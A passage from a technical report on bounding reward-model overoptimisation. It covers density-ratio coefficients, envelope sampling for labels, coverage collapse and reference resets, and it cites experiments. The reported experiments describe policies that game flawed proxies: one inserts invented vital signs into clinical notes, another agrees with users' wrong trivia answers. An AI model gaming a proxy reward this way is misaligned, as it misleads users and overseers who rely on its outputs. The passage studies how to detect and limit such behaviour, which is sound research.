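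The looseness of the bound can't be relied on as a safety margin for such mistakes. The factor of 745 came from normally distributed errors, which a policy can exploit only gradually. The errors that a sample misses are rare and large, and for these the bound can be exact, as it was for the medical assistant.

Labelling some of the optimised policy's responses partly tests the inputs to the bound. If the measured average error is clearly above the bound, at least one input is wrong. If it is below the bound, the inputs may still be wrong, because the labelled responses may not include rare errors.

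### What to report beside the bound

The next table shows what an evaluator should report, using a medical assistant with best-of-16 and a ten-point scale as an example.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The prompts and responses used to measure the error | 2,000 prompts from the assistant's users, with one fresh reference response to each |
| The source of the true reward | Doctors who checked every cited study |
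| The average error, its standard deviation and the largest error found | 0.1, 0.6 and 4 points |
| The allowance for larger errors that did not appear | Up to 10 points on 0.15% of reference responses |
| C and how the evaluator obtained it | 8.3, from the formula for best-of-16 |
| The bound on the average error after optimisation | 1.7 points, or 2.0 with the allowance |
| The average error measured after optimisation | 0.5 points, from 500 labelled responses |

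An evaluator who estimated C from samples should also report the number of samples, the policy they came from and the share of the total that came from the largest ratio. In the example, the measured 0.5 points is the better estimate of the assistant's ordinary error. The bound of 2.0 points also covers errors too rare to appear among the 500 labelled responses.

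## Lowering the coefficient with new data or a new reference policy

The coefficient C compares the optimised policy with the distribution on which the designer measured the proxy's error. So far that distribution has been the reference policy, but the derivation works for any distribution ρ that gives nonzero probability to every response the optimised policy can produce. The density ratio becomes w = π/ρ, and ε becomes the root-mean-square error on responses drawn from ρ. Labelling new responses can therefore lower C even if the policy stays the same.

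### Drawing half the labels from the optimised policy

Suppose the designer draws half the labelled responses from the reference policy and half from the optimised one. Then ρ is at least π/2 for every response, so w and C are both at most 2, however far the policy has moved.

In the earlier example of a rare error, the proxy overrated one response by 1,000, and optimisation raised that response's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 0.01, which gave a gap of 10 between the proxy and true rewards. The value of w relative to the half-and-half mixture is 2 for this response and 0.995 for every other.

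| Distribution labelled | C | ε | Bound | Labels for a 95% chance of seeing the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 100,000 | 0.032 | 10 | 3 billion |
| Half from each policy | 1.005 | 71 | 71 | 600 |

The lower C does not give a smaller bound, because ε rises from 0.032 to 71. The response makes up 0.5% of the mixture, so its error now dominates the average. A designer who combined the new C with the old ε would calculate a bound of 0.03, about 300 times below the actual gap. The mixture's advantage, shown in the last column, is that a designer can feasibly collect 600 labels, find the error and correct the proxy.

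After the correction, the designer needs fresh labels from the mixture to measure ε again, because the corrected proxy was fitted to the old ones. Optimising against this proxy also produces a new policy, and the limit of 2 does not apply to it. Because half of the labels came from the reference policy, the new policy's C against the mixture is still at most twice its C against the reference policy.

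### Online samples without new labels

Some training methods sample new responses from the current policy without having anyone label them. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares these online methods with offline ones such as DPO, which train only on a fixed set of preference pairs. The online method it studies fits a reward model to the same pairs, then uses new samples to optimise the policy and calculate its KL penalty.

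They prove that DPO needs all-policy coverage, measured by the maximum ratio. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, both with a true reward of zero, and never produces a third. With β = 0.1, a policy that gives each of the first two a probability of about 45.2% has an implicit reward of −0.01 for both, close to the true value. But it gives the third response the remaining probability, about 9.5%, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. Preference labels cannot reveal the problem, because the two labelled responses have equal implicit rewards, just as their true rewards are equal. The proof shows that such a policy can fit the data accurately, but not that training will find it. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be very large instead of infinite.

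The online method avoids this failure if the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′. The optimised policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then at most 2R′/β, and the guarantee needs coverage only for policies within that bound. Song and colleagues measure this coverage by the largest density ratio between any such policy and the reference, and acknowledge that this ratio can be exponentially large. For a language model, the requirement may be little weaker than all-policy coverage, because a small KL divergence still allows very large ratios on rare responses, as in the example above.

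The earlier limit for the exact KL-penalised policy is more useful. With these scores, that policy's density ratio is at most exp(2R′/β), however rare the response. Song and colleagues still conjecture that this online method cannot achieve a meaningful guarantee under single-policy coverage, because a KL penalty is too weak to make the method pessimistic.

They also propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds to DPO's loss a KL penalty calculated on samples from the current policy. On the Reddit summarisation task, with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. The method needs no new labels and no separate reward model, though its win rate was still below that of PPO, a widely used online algorithm. The online samples limit the drift without providing new information about the true reward.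 A KL divergence of 49 nats implies a C above 10²¹, so the basic bound is still useless for the resulting policy.

### Labelling responses that optimisation might favour

A designer who can label only a few responses has to choose which ones to label. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study a designer who labels n responses from a distribution ρ, uses the labels to correct the proxy, and then trains the original policy against the corrected proxy r̂ with a KL penalty. Their β is the reciprocal of the β in this report, and the formulas below use the latter.

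Their theorem considers the rewards (1 − t)·r̂ + t·r*, which change gradually from the corrected proxy to the true reward as t goes from 0 to 1. Each of these rewards has its own best penalised policy, π_t. Let K be the largest value of π_t/ρ for any response and any t. Then

loss ≤ K · Var_ρ(r* − r̂) / (2β).

As in the results of Zhao and colleagues, the loss is the shortfall in the KL-penalised objective, not the regret in true reward. To prove the theorem, they first show that the loss is exactly

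(1/β) · ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · Var_{π_t}(r* − r̂) dt.

The designer can measure the variance of the error only under ρ. Moving from ρ to π_t multiplies this variance by at most K, and the integral of 1 − t from 0 to 1 is one half. The theorem uses a maximum ratio instead of C because it bounds a squared error under one distribution using the squared error under another.

The designer cannot calculate K because they do not know r*, but they can list the policies that might plausibly result and choose the ρ that covers all of them best. This is the envelope distribution, which takes the highest probability that any plausible policy gives each response and rescales these values to sum to one. For example, suppose the two plausible policies over three responses are (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.8). The highest probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, which sum to 1.8, so the envelope is about (0.44, 0.11, 0.44).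 The maximum density ratio is 1.8 against the envelope and 2 against an equal mixture of the two policies. Labelling responses from the first policy alone would leave the third response unlabelled.

For a language model, Dandapanthula and colleagues treat a reward as plausible if its difference from the original proxy has a limited variance and a range of at most S. The envelope then depends only on each response's probability s under the policy optimised for the original proxy. When the range is the tighter limit, the designer can sample from the envelope by drawing from that policy and accepting each response with probability proportional to

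1 / (s + (1 − s)·e^(−S/β)).

If S/β is 2, the sampler accepts a response with s = 0.001 about four times as often as one with s = 0.5. The paper acknowledges that the designer cannot check whether the true reward lies within the assumed range.

A simplified case shows how many labels this can save. Suppose that 100 bad responses together make up 1% of the reference policy's output, that the proxy overrates them all equally, and that each label corrects the proxy only on the response labelled. Finding all 100 takes about 52,000 labels on average when sampling from the reference policy. It takes about 520 when sampling from the envelope, if optimisation is strong enough that the envelope divides its probability almost equally among them. A reward model that generalises from one bad response to similar ones would need fewer labels in both cases.

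### Experiments with envelope sampling

Dandapanthula and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The proxy was a larger Qwen3 model that scored the notes for completeness, and it rewarded notes containing invented vital signs, such as blood pressure. GPT-5.6 Terra provided the reference scores in place of doctors, and another GPT-5.6 model used eight labelled notes to rewrite the proxy's scoring rules.

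Before training, 1.6% of notes contained at least three invented vital signs. After 128 training updates, this rose to 19.8% when the labelled notes came from the original model and fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope. Quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.651 to 0.563 with the original model's notes and rose to 0.658 with the envelope's.

Labelling notes from the proxy-optimised policy, without the envelope's reweighting, worked at least as well. The next table shows the results after 64 updates, with 192 notes in each row.

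| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality | Notes with at least three invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.589 | 29 | 6.7 |
| Proxy-optimised policy | 0.680 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 | 4.6 |

The envelope and the proxy-optimised policy had 17 of their 24 selected notes in common over three runs, so little could be learned about the reweighting from the experiment. The experiment also does not test the theorem's bound. The sampler's target acceptance rate was 80%, with 1/β equal to 10 and S at least 2. By the paper's formula, these values imply a limit on K of at least 0.8·e²⁰, or about 390 million.

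In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user suggested a wrong answer, and the proxy rewarded agreement with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising for the uncorrected proxy raised this to 37.7%. When the proxy was corrected with 256 labels, the error rate was 33.5% if the labelled answers came from the original model, 4.8% if they came from the proxy-optimised policy and 2.1% if they came from the envelope.

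The reweighting mattered most in a simulation with four rare bad responses, which the proxy scored at 8, 5, 3 and 1.5 although each had a true reward of −1. With β = 0.5, the optimised policy returned the first response more than 99% of the time. The second appeared in about one label in 400, whether the labels came from the optimised policy or from an equal mixture of it and the reference policy. After the designer corrected the proxy's score for the first response, the same training gave the second a probability of about 96%, so the new policy's density ratio against the mixture was nearly 400. With 64 labels, the loss stayed above 3.4 for both sources, close to its level without labels, but fell below 0.2 with the envelope.

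Which responses are best to label also depends on the training method. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) studies pessimistic training on a fixed dataset in which only some rewards have labels. Its bound has one term for the dataset, which labelling cannot reduce, and another for reward uncertainty in the states that the best policy visits. A designer who uses a pessimistic method should therefore concentrate labels on the responses that good policies would produce. Without pessimism, the designer also has to look for responses that the proxy overrates.

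### Coverage collapse

A designer can also change the reference policy during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse this as a way to make training more efficient in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They assume that the algorithm observes the exact reward of every response it samples, so their analysis has no proxy to overoptimise.

One measure of how well a policy covers the best responses is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability that the policy gives a best response. For a single prompt, 1 divided by this probability is the expected number of draws needed to get a best response. The average over prompts equals C* when the comparator is the policy conditioned on giving a best response. In coverage collapse, this average becomes very large during training even though the average reward is rising.

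An example with three responses shows how a decline can start.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Gradient of its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/6 | 1 | +0.026 |
| Good | 3/4 | 0.9 | +0.044 |
| Worthless | 1/12 | 0 | −0.070 |

A response's logit is the number that determines its probability before rescaling. The logit's gradient is the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.842. The good response's logit rises more than the best one's because the policy produces the good response far more often. A small step raises the average reward but makes the best response slightly less likely.

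Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a problem in which such losses become severe. The initial policy needs at most six draws on average to find a best response. During training, that number becomes exponential in 1/√ε′, where ε′ is the permitted shortfall in reward, and so does the number of steps needed to recover. This happens even with exact gradients, so random sampling is not the cause. A KL penalty towards the initial policy does not prevent it, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to come close to the highest reward.

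### What a reference reset changes

A reset replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty with the latest trained policy. Each round can then use a strong penalty, which keeps the next policy close and makes the optimisation easier, while the gains from successive rounds add up. If every round finds its exact optimum, the policy after t rounds is proportional to

π_ref · exp(t·r*/β),

and its shortfall from the highest possible reward is at most β·log(C*)/t. This is also the policy that a single exact run with penalty β/t would produce. Resetting therefore changes how easily training gets there and not where it ends up.

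The guarantee still holds if each round has a small error. For example, suppose β is 1, the initial policy needs six draws on average to find a best response, and the permitted shortfall is 0.05. The theorem then requires 50 rounds, each ending within about 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats of its exact optimum. On at least 77% of prompts, the policy remains at least half as likely as the initial policy to give a best response throughout these rounds.

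That tolerance is strict, and proving that an algorithm can meet it requires further assumptions. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that simplified versions of several common algorithms, including PPO and the method used for the Kimi models, can meet it in a polynomial number of steps. These proofs assume that the policy's logits and the true reward are weighted sums of the same fixed features. A further result covers more general policies for a version of PPO with clipping, but it assumes that each round's optimisation succeeds.

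### Small steps with an imperfect proxy

If the designer replaces the exact reward with a proxy, the formula for repeated resets becomes π_ref · exp(t·r̂/β), so every round also amplifies the proxy's errors. The next table assumes exact optimisation, normally distributed scores with standard deviation s, and β = 2s.

| Rounds | C against the previous policy | C against the original policy | KL from the original policy (nats) |
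|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 55 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.28 | 8.9 million | 8 |

KL grows with the square of the number of rounds, and C grows exponentially with that square, even though each step looks harmless. Multiplying the eight coefficients of 1.28 would give only 7.4, which is too low because coefficients don't multiply across steps that all move in the same direction. A designer who measured ε on the original policy's responses needs to use the third column. Reporting only the divergence from the latest reference policy would hide nearly all the drift.

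New labels in every round change this calculation. Applying the centred bound to each step and adding the results gives

total rise in average error ≤ Σ √(chi-squared_k) · sd_k(e),

where chi-squared_k compares the policy after round k with the one before it, and sd_k(e) is the standard deviation of the error under the earlier policy. If scores and errors are jointly normal and the errors have standard deviation σ, eight rounds give a bound of 4.3σ. Labels from the original policy alone give the 2,980σ calculated earlier, and the actual rise is at most 4σ. The designer must label responses from every intermediate policy to obtain the smaller bound.

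Small steps also make rare errors easier to catch. In the medical example, optimisation made answers with invented studies 5,000 times as common. Suppose instead that no answer can become more than five times as common in one round. If 75 labelled answers from the current policy contain no errors, then with 95% confidence the next policy's average error is below 1 point. A single step with a ratio of 5,000 would need 75,000 such labels for the same confidence, whereas six smaller steps would need 450 in total. By the fourth round, invented studies could make up 6% of answers, and a sample of 75 would almost certainly include one.

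Correcting the proxy does not undo earlier errors if the reference is reset to the current policy between rounds. After two rounds with proxies r̂₁ and r̂₂, the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp((r̂₁ + r̂₂)/β), so a mistake in r̂₁ remains even if r̂₂ is perfect. Suppose the first round raised the probability of a mediocre response from 10⁻⁹ to 0.01, and the corrected proxy scores it the same as other responses. Training from the reset reference would leave the probability at 0.01, whereas training from the original policy would return it to about 10⁻⁹. Starting again from the original policy takes another full training run, but it is safer when labelling reveals a serious error.
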